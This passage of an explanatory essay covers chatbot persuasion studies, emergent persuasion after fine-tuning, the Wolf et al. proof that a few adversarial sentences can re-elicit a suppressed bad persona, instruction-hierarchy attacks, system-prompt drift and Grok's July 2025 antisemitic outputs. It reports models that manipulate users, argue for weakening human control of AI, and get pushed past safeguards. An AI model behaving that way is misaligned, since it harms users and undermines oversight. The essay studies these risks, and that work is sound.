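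But the restriction changed more than the number of facts. Participants felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, though these ratings fell only about half as far. Long, instant replies may also leave people less time to think of objections. And because every model was told to argue with information, the experiment can't show how well a charming character with few facts would do. The best evidence that facts persuade people is that the difference between AI and humans more or less disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims. But they didn't assign the number of claims at random, so something correlated with it could be responsible.

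The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Claude raised donations by 21.3p per person compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6p.

Facts don't fully explain this result. Claude had instructions to explain what donations achieve, but participants also found it more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They rated it higher on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, including helping them make a concrete plan to give. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. So character may influence people's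 actions more than their opinions.

Even so, removing the character may not remove the influence. If a provider removed the name, the jokes and the sympathy, the impersonal model that remained could still answer a doubtful voter with 37 claims in a few minutes. On this evidence, it would probably still shift opinions. It is unknown how much of the effect would remain, because neither study compared a warm character with a flat one giving the same facts.

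The effect of a single conversation also fades. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, most of them ten months after taking part. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. These were paid conversations between strangers on set issues. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening might hear the argument again before its effect fades.

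### A month with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a trial closer to that situation. They made five versions of a Llama model by altering its internal state as it ran (activation steering). The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in the user's life. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional subjects, and the rest British politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

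Participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, but no more helpful. They also became more attached to the warm versions. On 100-point scales, they felt 10.3 points better understood and were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. Their reliance on the chatbot, which included acting on its advice, was 2.7 points higher.

The subject of the conversation affected reliance more than the character did. People who discussed their emotions scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened over the month. A businesslike chatbot that someone talks to about their divorce every night could therefore gain more influence over them than a charming one they talk to about tax policy.

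Making a very warm character less warm could make it more appealing. Attachment and the desire for future AI companionship peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off somewhat. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became warmer each year. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway between Llama's ordinary manner and the version people became most attached to.

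Over the month, 23 per cent of participants became sadder at the end of conversations while liking the chatbot less. The researchers treat this as a sign of dependency. They estimate that using a warm version instead of a cold one leads to one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if they also discuss emotional subjects instead of politics. Compared with cold versions, warm ones brought no measurable improvement in mental health or loneliness over the month.

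The trial also shows that a persona can change beliefs. After a month, users of the warm versions were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, although most people still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no such effect. No one had instructed the models to argue for AI consciousness. The warm versions did claim to have feelings, and some users may have believed them, but this is still persuasion through a persona rather than a list of facts.

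It remains unclear whether a month of friendship with a chatbot would help it change someone's vote. The trial's main results concern attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, not opinions on policy. They also mostly compare warm versions of the chatbot with deliberately cold ones, so the difference between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one is probably smaller.

Human-like features don't reliably earn trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, tested versions of a GPT-4o chatbot with 2,400 people in six countries. Some versions had a human name, a casual style and a less regular typing speed, some had a warm and empathetic manner, and some had both. The version with both seemed more human than the plainest one, but no more competent or intelligent. These features didn't consistently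 increase trust, as measured by survey questions and a game played for money. Features that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another. A rule that banned human names and emojis everywhere would therefore have unpredictable effects on trust.

### How training for engagement picks a character

A company can end up with a persuasive character that nobody asked for, simply because it rewards whatever keeps people talking. Suppose a new chatbot sounds like a brisk expert in 70 per cent of conversations, a friendly tutor in 25 per cent and a gossip in 5 per cent. Users come back the next day after 40, 50 and 80 per cent of these conversations respectively. Suppose also that each round of training follows a simple rule:

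new share of a character ∝ old share × rate at which its users come back

The gossip persona appears in 52 per cent of conversations after five rounds and in 94 per cent after ten. These numbers are invented, and real training is messier. But the rule made the persona more common even though it had no goal of keeping people on the app and was only inclined to gossip.

In the router example from Marks and colleagues, the model chooses between characters during a conversation, so one user might get a gossip and another an admirer. In their similar example about lying, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could write as Alice most of the time and switch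 to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets a false impression either way, but in the second case neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know.

The reward model from the 2025 persuasion experiments was simpler than a router, because it chose between draft replies rather than between characters. Selecting drafts for persuasiveness made the small Llama model about 50% more persuasive without changing its parameters.

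If a router did form, Marks and colleagues expect it to be crude, with a goal that is easy to predict from the training, so the reward is the place to look for trouble. Developers often train on people's reactions to single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues found that warmth appeals most in early sessions. Their warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A company that trains on first impressions will therefore favour warmer characters than its regular users would choose. User feedback also seems to have contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for being too flattering.

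### Persuasion that nobody requested

In the political experiments, the models were told to persuade. A chatbot that started persuading people without being told to would be harder to notice, and a company could produce one by accident by training a model to sell shoes or raise money for charity.

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, would try to persuade users without being asked to. They gave it a claim and a message from a simulated user who doubted the claim, and asked it only to respond accordingly. Another model judged whether the reply was an attempt to persuade the user of the claim. The 600 claims ranged from harmless facts to statements in favour of kidnapping and torture.

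The researchers first used activation steering to push the model towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. The steered models showed these traits but didn't reliably try to persuade more often, and on most types of claim they tried slightly less often. This is unsurprising for sycophancy, since a sycophantic model would agree with the user's doubts. But the researchers also steered the model towards persuasion itself, using 36 pairs of persuasive and unpersuasive replies, and this didn't work reliably either.

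Fine-tuning did work. The researchers trained one copy of the model on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims, after removing all the deceptive ones. They trained another on replies by a stereotypically evil character. The table gives the percentage of first replies that tried to persuade the user of the claim.

| Type of claim | Original model | Trained on harmless persuasion | Trained on evil replies |
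|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 91 | 93 | 6 |
| Harmless opinions | 59 | 72 | 29 |
| Controversial opinions | 78 | 77 | 30 |
| Conspiracy theories | 23 | 59 | 70 |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25 | 33 | 59 |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0 | 4 | 82 |

The copy trained only on harmless persuasion still began to argue for conspiracy theories in most cases. It told one simulated user, who had called kidnapping and torture wrong, that such measures may sometimes be necessary to prevent greater harm.

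One explanation is that the training brought out an advocate, a type of character who always takes a side. A simpler one is that the model may have learned to argue for whatever claim it saw, since every training example was a claim followed by an argument for it. But the simpler explanation doesn't account for the times the trained model took a firm stand against a claim, which the scoring didn't count as persuasion. Training on arguments both for and against claims would help distinguish the two explanations.

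The experiment used one small model and one set of persuasive arguments, and an AI judged the results. It counted attempts to persuade, not successes, and attempts on clearly harmful acts rose only from 0 to 4 per cent. Steering failed here but might work on other models or at other strengths. Still, a business customer who fine-tunes a well-behaved model on its best sales pitches could plausibly change how the model talks about vaccines, and would have no obvious reason to check.

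The original model's scores also make "by default" harder to define. Before any extra training, the model tried to persuade doubters of 91 per cent of harmless facts, and most people would want it to. If a provider trained away all unrequested persuasion, its chatbot wouldn't correct users' mistakes.

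## The proof that a suppressed behaviour can return, and its assumptions

Post-training can make a bad persona very rare, but a user who wants that persona can steer the model towards it, because everything they type changes which character is likely to come next.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a mathematical argument called Behavior Expectation Bounds. They proved that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, and some further assumptions hold, there is a prompt that will make it behave badly almost all the time. They estimate that the prompt needs only a few sentences. The mathematics is fairly simple and I see no reason to doubt it, so whether the result applies to real chatbots depends on how well the assumptions fit them.

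### A model as a mixture

The framework scores every sentence for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). If the behaviour is politeness, an insult might score −0.9 and a thank-you +0.8. A model's score is the average over the sentences it is likely to produce, so a well-behaved model scores close to +1.

Wolf and colleagues then write the model as a mixture of two parts:

P = α P(bad) + (1 − α) P(good)

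P is the probability that the model gives to a stretch of text, and P(bad) and P(good) are the probabilities that a badly behaved model and a well-behaved one would give to the same text. The weight of the bad part before any prompt is α, as if one of the two parts were chosen at random at the start of each text and the bad one had probability α. The idea is that training text comes from many sources, some polite and some toxic, which can be sorted into two groups. In the terms of the persona selection model, the bad part is all the unpleasant characters combined.

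The other important quantity is β, which measures how easily text tells the two parts apart. For a sentence typical of the bad part, one can compare how probable it is under each part and take the logarithm of the ratio. On average, this comes to at least β per sentence. If β is 5, each such sentence is typically about 148 times (e⁵) more probable under the bad part than under the good one. (All the logarithms here are natural ones.)

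Finally, the tolerance ε is how close the model must come to the bad part's behaviour for the prompt to count as a success. If the bad part always averages −0.8 or worse and ε is 0.1, the prompt must bring the model's average below −0.7.

### How context shifts the weights

A prompt changes the weights of the two parts through Bayes' rule:

new odds of the bad part = old odds × P(bad) of the prompt ÷ P(good) of the prompt

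Here, unlike in post-training, the parameters stay fixed and only the text in the context changes.

For models in Meta's Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 18, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. The table shows what happens from that starting weight, and from one a thousand times smaller, if β is 5 and every sentence in the prompt provides exactly that much evidence.

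| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad part | Weight if it starts a thousand times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 66 million | 1 in 66 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 440,000 | 1 in 440 million |
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 6 | Over 99.99% | 99.4% |

The change is sudden. A tester who stopped after two sentences would see bad behaviour in about one reply in 3,000 and could reasonably conclude that the model was safe, but after two more sentences the bad part would dominate.

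### The length of the prompt

Theorem 1 puts a number on this. If the assumptions hold, there is a prompt that brings the model within ε of the bad part's behaviour, and it needs no more than

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. The term log(1/α) is the head start of the good part, log(1/ε) is the extra margin needed to get within the tolerance, and log 4 is a constant left over from the proof. Dividing by β converts the total into sentences. With log(1/α) = 18, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, this gives

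(18 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 5 ≈ 4.3 sentences.

Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds log(1,000) ≈ 6.9 to the bracket, or about 1.4 sentences. This reduction would be a large improvement for ordinary users, but someone trying to bring the persona back would need at most another sentence or two. Rarity is a poor defence because each sentence of evidence multiplies the odds of the bad part, so a few sentences can cancel a very large ratio.

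Generating several replies and sending only the best-behaved one doesn't help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to make a chatbot more persuasive, and a provider could use it to make one safer. Wolf and colleagues show that choosing the best of n replies adds log(n)/β sentences to the guaranteed length. When β is 5, choosing from 100 replies would add only about 0.9 sentences, and every answer would take far more computation.

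Post-training could even make the guaranteed prompt shorter. The estimated β was about five times higher for the chat version of Llama 2 than for its base model, so post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive. If, to use invented numbers, it raised log(1/α) from 5 to 25 and β from 1 to 5, the bad part would become almost 500 million times rarer, but the guaranteed length would fall from 8.7 sentences to 5.7. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. Their experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since the base model produced bad replies after a single sentence and the chat version didn't.

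### Protective prompts and refusals

A provider can also put a protective system prompt before the conversation. In this framework, that prompt is evidence for the good part, and enough evidence for the bad part can outweigh it. Theorem 2 shows that the length of text guaranteed to bring the behaviour back grows roughly in proportion to the length of the protective prompt. With the measured values, each protective sentence adds between one and a half and three sentences to that length, plus some smaller terms.

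The theorem gives a length at which some prompt is sure to work, but a shorter one might also work, so the result does not guarantee protection. The proof also treats the protective prompt as a typical piece of good behaviour, whereas a real system prompt is a set of instructions that developers train models to follow. The proof therefore doesn't show how well those instructions hold up over a long conversation, which has to be measured.

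Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat with ten adversarial prompts, collecting 32 replies after each sentence and sorting them by hand. On agreeableness, the replies turned bad after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. Llama's default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

The model's own replies also offer some protection. If a user asks for a racist statement and the model declines, the refusal becomes part of the context and counts as evidence for the good part. Theorem 3 shows that a user may therefore need more text to elicit bad behaviour over a conversation than in a single message, and the extra amount grows with the length of the model's replies. But once the replies turn bad, they count as evidence for the bad part, and the conversation may not recover by itself.

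These measurements are now mainly of historical interest, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and the figures cover only a few behaviours. Nobody can extract the badly behaved part of a real model, so the researchers used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly instead. The figure of 4.3 sentences therefore illustrates well how the formula works, but it is not an estimate for any chatbot on sale in 2026.

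### Newer tests of the same idea

Later researchers have asked whether context changes a model's behaviour as Bayes' rule predicts. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested seven post-trained models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They measured how the probability of a behaviour rose with the number of examples of it in the context, then fitted a formula with separate terms for the behaviour's starting weight and the model's knowledge of it.

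They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the post-training that teaches it to follow instructions. Post-training lowered the starting weight of the harmful behaviours, but with enough context the weight still climbed to about its maximum, as one would expect if post-training reduces α and leaves the bad part intact.

Arora and colleagues claim only that their results are compatible with a Bayesian account. The results don't prove that language models follow Bayes' rule, since formulas that don't assume this fitted the data about as well. They also found a possible way to stop suppressed behaviour from returning, in very small models that they trained from scratch on artificial data. Light post-training mostly changed how much weight the models initially gave each pattern, but heavier post-training damaged what they knew about the unwanted patterns. One method also damaged their knowledge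 of the wanted pattern.

The closest match to the proof comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They studied five personas in Llama 3.1 8B, including a psychopathic one and a narcissistic one, by asking the model whether it would make various statements. They modelled the log odds of an answer that fits the persona as a sum:

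starting value + evidence from context + shift from activation steering

The researchers fitted this formula to some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how much context would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. A real model therefore shows a sudden change like the one in the table above.

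But the evidence from context grew more slowly than the number of examples, so later examples counted for less than early ones. Wolf and colleagues cover this case in an appendix. If the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly enough, a successful prompt still exists, but it is longer. For example, if total evidence grows with the square root of the prompt's length, the prompt needs about 19 sentences instead of 4.3, and making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds 14 sentences instead of 1.4. Training that reduces α may therefore be considerably more useful than Theorem 1 implies.

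Yes-or-no answers from a small model are also very different from a conversation in which a chatbot persuades someone. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages and considered only two possibilities at a time, the persona or its absence. Neither they nor Arora and colleagues tested a leading commercial model.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives a rough idea of how quickly a model adjusts to a character in ordinary text. It measured the probability a model assigned to each token of text written in the voices of three personas. The opening tokens were much less probable without a prompt describing the persona than with one. Most of this difference disappeared over several dozen tokens, or a few sentences. The paper interprets this as a Bayesian shift away from the Assistant, but calls the interpretation speculative. A model that only picked up the text's vocabulary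 and style would probably show a similar pattern.

### Whether a bad part exists

The proof requires α to be greater than zero. For single sentences, this is almost certainly true of every chatbot, because the standard calculation that turns a model's output into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Software can discard unlikely tokens afterwards, but it won't necessarily discard the harmful ones.

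Common forms of post-training don't reach zero either. Many developers reward good replies while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the most a model can gain from training for a given distance from that starting point. The paper doesn't discuss α, but the mathematics of this kind of training suggests that α stays above zero. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each text by a factor that depends on its reward, and no finite reward makes that factor zero. If the penalty has a strength of 1 and bad texts earn 20 points less than good ones, they become about 485 million times rarer relative to good ones. By Theorem 1, with β at 5, that adds four sentences to the prompt needed to bring the behaviour back.

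However, the proof needs more than a small chance of a bad sentence. It needs a bad part that persists. Consider two imaginary chatbots that each produce one manipulative sentence in every thousand:

- In chatbot A, each manipulative sentence is a separate accident. After one of them, the chance that the next sentence is manipulative is still one in a thousand.
- In chatbot B, a manipulative character writes one conversation in every thousand from start to finish. After one manipulative sentence, the next is almost certain to be manipulative too.

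A tester who sampled single sentences couldn't tell chatbots A and B apart, but the theorem applies only to B. In A, the chance of ten manipulative sentences in a row is 1 in 10³⁰, and longer runs are even less likely, so A has no lasting bad part with a fixed weight for context to bring out.

Real models are probably more like B, as emergent misalignment and the toxic persona feature suggest. Further evidence comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who found that examples of a persona made the model more likely to continue it. I find this evidence fairly convincing for crude characters such as the tyrant that Copilot produced in 2024.

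But post-training could in principle remove the persistence without reducing α to zero. If a model always changed the subject after harmful text, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the anthrax test, bad text would lead to good text, and the context would no longer work as the proof requires. For the theorem not to apply, though, the model would have to recover this way in every context, which a handful of successful tests can't establish.

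Another assumption is stronger than the proof needs. Wolf and colleagues require the bad part to behave badly on average after every possible prompt, but even a con man will answer honestly when asked how long to boil an egg. The proof of Theorem 1 uses this assumption only for the prompt it constructs, so the model could still be made to misbehave even if the bad part answered a few harmless questions honestly.

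### Defences outside the proof

The theorems concern a model whose parameters are frozen. If someone discovers a prompt that works, the provider can retrain the model to resist it, but the retrained model is a new mixture with its own α. Unless α is zero or the bad part no longer persists, the theorems apply again and some other prompt will work. Retraining can make such prompts harder to find, which may help a lot in practice, but the provider can't eliminate them by patching one at a time.

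The proof doesn't apply to content filters, because they can block a manipulative reply whatever probability the model gave it. Filters have theoretical limits too, but for different reasons.

The proof doesn't cover activation steering either. In a later paper with some of the same authors, *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) concluded that steering can guarantee good behaviour under the conditions of their framework, but makes the model less helpful. In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, however, a fixed amount of steering only changes the starting odds, so a long enough context could still outweigh it.

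Someone also has to supply the prompt. Theorem 1 shows that a suitable prompt exists, and another theorem adds an assumption to show that such prompts are common among long texts typical of the bad part. Neither theorem gives the probability that an ordinary user will write one. Someone asking for help with a cover letter is very unlikely to type four sentences that are each 148 times more probable under the bad part.

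Some users may bring back a suppressed behaviour without meaning to. For instance, someone who role-plays a romance with a jealous partner every evening provides plenty of text that fits a manipulative character. How often this leads to harm would have to be measured, and it will depend heavily on the product, since a companion app presumably has far more of these conversations than a coding assistant.

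### Persuasion that builds slowly

The proof fits persuasion poorly in one respect, because its framework scores single sentences, whereas persuasion often builds over a whole conversation. "You can always talk to me" is a kind thing to tell someone after a bad day, but the same sentence may have quite a different effect if a chatbot repeats it every night to a man who has stopped seeing his friends.

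Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that longer outputs would need a different scoring rule, and suggest scoring paragraphs instead of sentences, which would change the values of α and β. One could also score whole conversations, but a prompt of 4.3 units would then be more than four conversations long. An attack of that length is conceivable against a chatbot with a memory, but it would not be quick.

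The proof also assumes that every sentence has a true score for the behaviour in question. This simplification is tolerable for insults but not for manipulation, which is hard to distinguish from rational persuasion. Two sensible evaluators could classify the same companion bot's messages differently and arrive at different values of α.

Even with agreed scores, β would probably be small. A manipulative companion and a kind one would write many of the same sentences, so each sentence would be weak evidence of which one was speaking. If β were 0.1 and the other numbers stayed the same, the guaranteed length would rise from 4.3 sentences to about 217. Few people would write that much to provoke a chatbot, but someone who talks to one every evening could easily reach that length within a few weeks.

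A long conversation isn't enough by itself, however. The text has to favour the bad part on balance, and the model's well-behaved replies count against it. Steady drift may also be less common than people assume. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model's behaviour diverged from that of a reference model over many turns. The divergence fluctuated around a limited level rather than continuing to grow, and the paper proposes that stabilising forces, such as the model's reliance on important parts of the context, pull it back. This is evidence that not every long conversation ends with the bad part in control. But the level at which a conversation settles could still be harmful, and an average over many conversations could hide a few that went badly wrong.

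### The meaning of "prevented" that the proof rules out

The proof shows that if a persistent bad persona remains in a model with any weight at all, some input can make the model produce it. Training that only makes the persona rarer won't change this, and neither will a longer system prompt.

The proof doesn't contradict the claim about default behaviour, because a chatbot whose bad part has a weight of one in 66 million can still behave well for almost everyone. It also doesn't rule out building a model that cannot produce the persona, because it assumes that developers haven't built one.

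The conclusion is strongest for blatant personas, because each of their sentences is easy to recognise and so provides a lot of evidence. It is much weaker for a friendly companion that gradually makes someone dependent, because both the scores and the value of β are in doubt. But a low rate in testing is not enough to support a provider's promise that its chatbot will never become a manipulative character. The provider also has to show that the model has lost the ability to produce the character or can't sustain it, or that something outside the proof, such as a filter, will reliably stop the character from reaching the user.

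## What a system prompt can and cannot hold in place

If a chatbot is too flattering, the provider's quickest remedy is to add a sentence to its system prompt, which requires no retraining and takes effect in the next conversation. But the sentence works like any other text in the context, by changing which words are likely to come next, and Theorem 2 of Wolf and colleagues implies that enough opposing text can outweigh it. Whether the instruction holds therefore depends largely on how much more weight the model gives to the provider's words than to the user's.

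### Whose instructions win

Developers train chat models to rank instructions by their source, a scheme called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from the general ability to follow instructions, because a model can follow instructions well and still obey the wrong person.

OpenAI ranks four sources of instructions, with the system message first, then the developer (a business that builds an app on the model), then the user, and finally the output of tools such as web search. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines this ranking as a procedure. It starts with every possible reply and goes through the sources in order, each time keeping only the replies that satisfy that source's instructions. If no replies would remain, the model ignores that source's instructions and moves on to the next.

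Suppose the provider of a companion app forbids the bot from discouraging users from seeing their friends. The developer asks for a playful voice, and a user asks for a jealous boyfriend who begs her to stay in tonight. The model can keep the playful voice without breaking the provider's rule, but it should ignore the user's request because any begging reply would break it. However, the instruction hierarchy protects only what the provider wrote down. If the provider had written only "You are a helpful assistant", the user's request would arguably conflict with nothing, and a model following the hierarchy would play the jealous boyfriend.

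Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the hierarchy when attacked. They rewarded it for obeying simple rules, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, while a second model wrote messages meant to make it break them. The second model could try a message, see whether it worked and revise it.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
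| Robustness to human attackers who adapted to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe replies with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Score on difficult science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| Score for the style users prefer | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Robustness is the share of prompts for which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction. The training used only rules that a short program could check, yet unsafe replies fell sharply, so the model seems to have learned something general about deferring to the provider. This is encouraging for rules about persuasion, which no short program can check. But "don't make users feel guilty" is much vaguer than "don't reveal the PIN", and a model could follow the ranking perfectly while misjudging what makes users feel guilty.

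Human attackers still succeeded nearly 12 per cent of the time. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) reports that training models to think about the ranking of instructions before they reply improved their performance on conflicting instructions by about 20 percentage points. Even so, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the boundary brittle, citing tests in which commercial models let a user's request override the system prompt.

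### How the prompt loses its pull

A system prompt can weaken even when nobody attacks it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful. At each round the researchers swapped in a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program checked whether the answer was still in French.

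Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it had never seen. In the terms of the last section, the partner's messages were evidence about the kind of conversation, and the model adjusted to them.

Li and colleagues suspected that the drift comes from a mechanism called attention. A model computes each new token by giving different weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 100 per cent. If all the weights were equal, a 300-token system prompt would get 30 per cent of the total in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1 per cent in one of 30,000. But in one part of a smaller Llama 2 model, the prompt's share stayed roughly level while the chatbot was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The researchers suggest that the user's messages cause the drops because they bring in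 new material, whereas the chatbot's own words stay close to the prompt. They acknowledge that they observed the falling attention and the drift together but didn't prove that one caused the other.

If drift comes from too little attention to the system prompt, a provider can increase that attention. Li and colleagues raised the prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, for example, a share of 10 per cent becomes 32 per cent. They also tried repeating the system prompt, hidden from the user, before the user's messages. Both methods reduced drift, and repetition worked better late in the conversation. But the more strongly the researchers applied either method, the worse the model did on MMLU exam questions, and repetition also takes up context space.

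Llama 2 is a very old model, but reminders have helped newer ones too. *Drift No More?* restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns to models playing customers of a shop or an airline. With the reminders, Llama 3.1 8B's divergence settled at a level about 14 per cent lower. In some cases the drift resumed after the reminder.

### A hundred rounds in character

Eight rounds is short for someone who talks to a companion bot every evening. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations of more than a hundred rounds, longer than 99.99 per cent of those in one large collection of real chats. The researchers used system prompts to assign eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, Nemotron and Gemini families. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character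 about its life or asked for ordinary things, such as a shortbread recipe or an itinerary for Lyon. The researchers inserted test questions at ten points along the way.

The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted practical help. This happened even though every conversation fit comfortably within the model's context window, so the system prompt was still available. Larger models stayed in character more consistently, but the effect still weakened in even the largest, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model tested.

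As the characters faded, the models went back to their default manner. By the last round, 41 per cent fewer word patterns distinguished a model playing a character from the same model without one. So if a provider uses a system prompt to cover up a bad default, the default is likely to return in long conversations. A system prompt that brings out a bad character in a well-behaved model should wear off too.

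Other conversations pull a model away from its default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews earlier work on this and singles out conversations with vulnerable users and those in which the model reflects on itself. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used recipes, travel plans and interviews with vampires, so little can be inferred from their results about what happens when a user is in distress. A persuasive persona could also do the most damage in those two kinds of conversation, and a provider can't count on the model returning to its default in them.

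A system prompt's influence can fade more slowly in some models than in others. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that rewarding consistency over whole conversations kept models closer to an assigned persona than training them to imitate examples. But this method requires training the model, not just changing its prompt.

### Grok in July 2025

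Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Users of his social network X can bring it into a public thread by tagging @grok. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's published system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), xAI instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a separate software update added old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. The next day @grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes an exchange in which a user asked why Hitler would be effective, and the bot recommended rounding people up and putting them in camps.

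To find the cause, xAI ran experiments on its instructions and blamed three passages, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes:

- The bot was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

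According to xAI, these lines made the bot put engagement above its core values and reinforce whatever views users had expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

None of the lines mentions Hitler or Jews. They describe someone blunt who matches the tone of the thread and wants a reaction. In a thread full of extremists, a model that predicts what such a person would post next can easily produce something like MechaHitler. According to xAI, the update changed the instructions and not the model's parameters, so the model must already have been able to write this character. Deleting the lines made the character less likely to appear but didn't remove the model's ability to write it.

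The instructions probably weren't the only cause of the change in @grok. It could read live posts on X, and Understanding AI describes a plausible feedback loop in which the name MechaHitler attracted attention, the bot saw this and then used the name in other threads. The Grok chatbot on xAI's website, which had no such feedback from other users, didn't change in the same way. But the faulty update also seems to have affected only @grok, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the audience.

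The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old instructions, reworked the surrounding software and published the new system prompt. It also withdrew the permission to be politically incorrect, but restored it on July 15, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This suggests xAI didn't regard that permission as the main cause. Outsiders have little way to check whether it was, because both sets of instructions were in force at once and xAI did the analysis itself.

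Prompts are easy to change, which is also a weakness. In May 2025, someone at xAI added an unauthorised instruction on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball. As Czopek reports, xAI promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Less than two months later, old instructions reached the model through a different part of the software. A published prompt may therefore not include everything the provider tells the model.

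The name MechaHitler also kept appearing after xAI removed the instructions. On July 15 xAI said that its newer model, Grok 4, had been searching the web when users asked for its surname, and had picked up the MechaHitler meme. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes the statement. xAI fixed the problem by changing the prompt again.

The New York Times tested what prompts alone can do by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over the previous months. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt and named the left under the July 6 prompt. The Decoder reports that by July 11 the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on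 social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage reproduced by FlowingData (2025). So a few sentences can change a chatbot's politics within days, but the provider can't be sure which way every answer will move.

### When users pick the character

Some providers let users choose a chatbot's personality, either from a menu of presets or by writing custom instructions that the software adds to each new conversation. This makes it harder to say what the chatbot does "by default". If a user picks the warmest preset on the first day, that user's default is a warm companion, and the provider's tests of the standard version may no longer apply.

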